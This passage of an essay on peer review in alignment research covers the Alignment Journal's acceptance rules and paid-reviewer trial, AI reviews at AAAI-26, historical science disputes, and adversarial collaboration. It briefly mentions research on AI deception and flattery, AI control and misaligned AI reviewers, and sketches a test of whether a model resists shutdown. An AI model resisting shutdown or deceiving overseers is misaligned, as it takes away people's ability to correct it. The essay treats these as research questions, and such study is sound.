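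LessWrong partly corrects for this with a yearly review that picks out about fifty older posts. A notice on *Announcing ILIAD* expresses the hope that the review judges lasting value better than votes do. But a commenter in *Review AI Alignment posts* predicted, without much confidence, that extending the review to the Alignment Forum would not produce good criticism of details, because typical commenters did not seem to know enough machine learning. The same commenter said that academic reviewers spend little effort on whether a problem matters, because they accept their field's judgment.

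Company reports can appear without outside review. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's own blog, describing work they had done in its Fellows Program. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Readers have to decide for themselves whether eight hours was enough for a fair comparison. Some rely on a selector they trust, such as Gasteiger, who describes the newsletter as "Obviously, subjective" in *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (2026).

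Conferences review papers, but often in a hurry. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from a conference in a neighbouring field, announced in October that it would stop relying on one deadline a year. Its editors explained that assigning all the reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability, not necessarily expertise.

AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. The Alignment Journal's founders describe a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review for less than a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest gaps in finding technical errors and raising new points. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed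 their evaluation. If this pattern holds, human reviewers should spend more time judging whether a paper matters.

### The Alignment Journal's rules

The Alignment Journal's editors accept papers based on three criteria. A paper is *correct* if its claims are worthy of belief and it states serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. It is *insightful* if it advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. It is *valuable* if it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A result that others cannot easily reproduce loses credit for correctness and value.

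The editors also want a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. They reject benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies that bring no conceptual advance and interpretability papers that report a finding without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They ask for more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for reasons the writer can explain. But the journal did not at first plan to publish replications of experiments, the kind of work that did most to clarify emergent misalignment.

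The Alignment Journal's founders tested two of their ideas, paying reviewers and publishing an abstract written by a reviewer, on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. Their published plan gives the trial's figures and a possible starting scale for the journal.

| Payment | ODYSSEY | Possible scale for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page ($500 for 20 pages) |
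| Excellent review | $400 | Double the above |
| Finishing early | Nothing | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Total per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

The ODYSSEY total is based on 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, plus the cost of the abstract. At that average, about half the reviews would be rated excellent, so the higher rate for excellent reviews would be a weak incentive. When the founders published these figures, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought. First reports arrived promptly and later replies slowly, but the conference deadlines could explain that. The trial had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers, so it can't show whether money improved the reviews.

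The reviewer abstracts are more promising, because readers can judge them directly. One anonymous reviewer described the main result of a paper on random networks as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems in a paper on decision theory rested on strong assumptions. Reviewers had instructions to describe specific weaknesses instead of calling a paper weak, so readers from another school could decide whether those weaknesses mattered to them. Reviewers and authors had very little conflict over the wording, but authors may withdraw a paper if they cannot accept the reviewer's abstract, which gives reviewers some reason to be gentle.

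The journal hides reviewers' names during review and, under its published plan, reveals them by default if it accepts the paper. The founders expect that most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers wrote the critique of scheming studies, will have to refuse the reviewing fee. They therefore plan to let reviewers donate it to charity.

On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could now submit, as planned. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review and none published. Three present formal models or theorems, including one on when a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can still be trusted to approve another AI's actions. The fourth reviews the limits of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

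### Lindeman, Morley and the unexplained map

Lindeman's paper would have fit the editors' scope, because he proposed principles for lakes in general, and their importance did not depend on his measurements of one lake. But his referees could still have rejected it under the criterion of correctness, and an editor who matched papers to experts would probably have chosen the same two referees. The reviewer abstract would have helped most, because Juday could have written there that the theory rested on a single unusual lake, and the editor could have printed the paper with that warning.

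Morley's argument was precise enough to be wrong. Whether it was worthy of belief in early 1963 depends on whether an editor applies that phrase to his reasoning, which was sound, or to his evidence, which was thin. Payment for speed might have shortened his months of waiting. Naming reviewers would not have helped, because the plan keeps their names confidential when a paper is rejected. He could, however, have published the review discussion, including the remark about martinis. The founders admit that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper.

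Mason and Raff's map of the magnetic stripes would have fared worse, because it reported a pattern they could not explain. It resembles an interpretability paper that describes what is inside a model but makes no formal claim. Yet without the map, Morley would have had nothing to reinterpret. Sheshadri and colleagues' planted flaws would probably break the rule against benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' training methods would probably break a rule against unprincipled techniques judged mainly by performance. Both could still be useful to the theorists the journal wants to attract.

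ILIAD's organisers said in 2025 that their new journal generally avoided subjects that already had good journals, and gave almost all interpretability as an example. This division of labour works as long as other venues keep publishing interpretability results and theorists keep reading them. It would work badly if the journal became so prestigious that collecting data seemed less important, and the field had only a few measurements to theorise about.

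The rules would have kept out both of Elias's imaginary papers. The editors say that a token connection to alignment is not enough, which rules out "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". His other paper, a brilliant solution to the wrong problem, is correct but would fail on insight and value if the reviewer knew the older results it repeats.

Clements's climax theory is a harder case. It could absorb every exception, so it was too imprecise to be proved wrong, but most American ecologists of the time believed in natural units and might not have noticed. Paying them to review the theory would not have changed their minds. The journal lets any researcher volunteer to review a paper listed on its site, so Gleason could have volunteered, although an editor would still have had to choose him.

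### Agreeing on a test in advance

Rivals can also examine the same evidence together. Tansley's 1911 excursion showed that doing so helps people find out where their terms differ but does not give them a test. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that joint work can reduce hostility between companies and give each a stake in the other's safety. That is plausible, but companies that bring their own tests can still disagree about which tests matter.

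In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for disputes about theory and cites earlier collaborations on loss aversion and envy. The hard part is finding an experiment where the two sides expect different results.

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a model resists being shut down or merely misreads an ambiguous order, and a neutral reader thinks both explanations equally likely. If the order is ambiguous, the first researcher predicts resistance in 60 per cent of runs and the second in 50 per cent. If the order is clear, the first still predicts 60 per cent but the second only 5. By Shannon's measure, where one bit would settle the question, a run with the ambiguous order should provide about 0.007 bits of information about who is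 right, and a run with the clear order about 0.28, nearly forty times as much. Testing the clear order should therefore settle the disagreement in far fewer runs.

*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) automates this choice. Each AI agent defends a theory, in this case about how people sort things into categories. The system works out where the theories' predictions differ, the agents propose experiments, and the system runs the one it expects to be most informative. So far the participants have been simulated using one of the competing models, so the researchers knew which theory was correct. The system separated two of the three theories more clearly than the third. A real dispute is harder because the true theory may not be among the competitors.

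No adversarial collaboration on an alignment experiment seems to have been published. The closest case, a project the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in 2024, was about forecasts. It asked people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and people who were sceptical to work out together why they disagreed. They understood one another better by the end, but their estimates of the risk stayed far apart. Much of their disagreement was about events decades away, which no experiment could settle in the meantime.

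Hubinger and Summerfield and colleagues would be better placed to try a joint test, because anyone with access to the models can rerun the studies they disagree about. They could agree on a set of models, a clear order, the dessert version of the conflict as a control, and judges who don't know which version each answer came from. They would still have to agree on what to call the result. Hubinger's claim that one violation is enough would need its own test, with both sides deciding in advance what counts as a violation. Titchener and Wundt never tried this, so Wundt could object to Herr W. only after Titchener had published.
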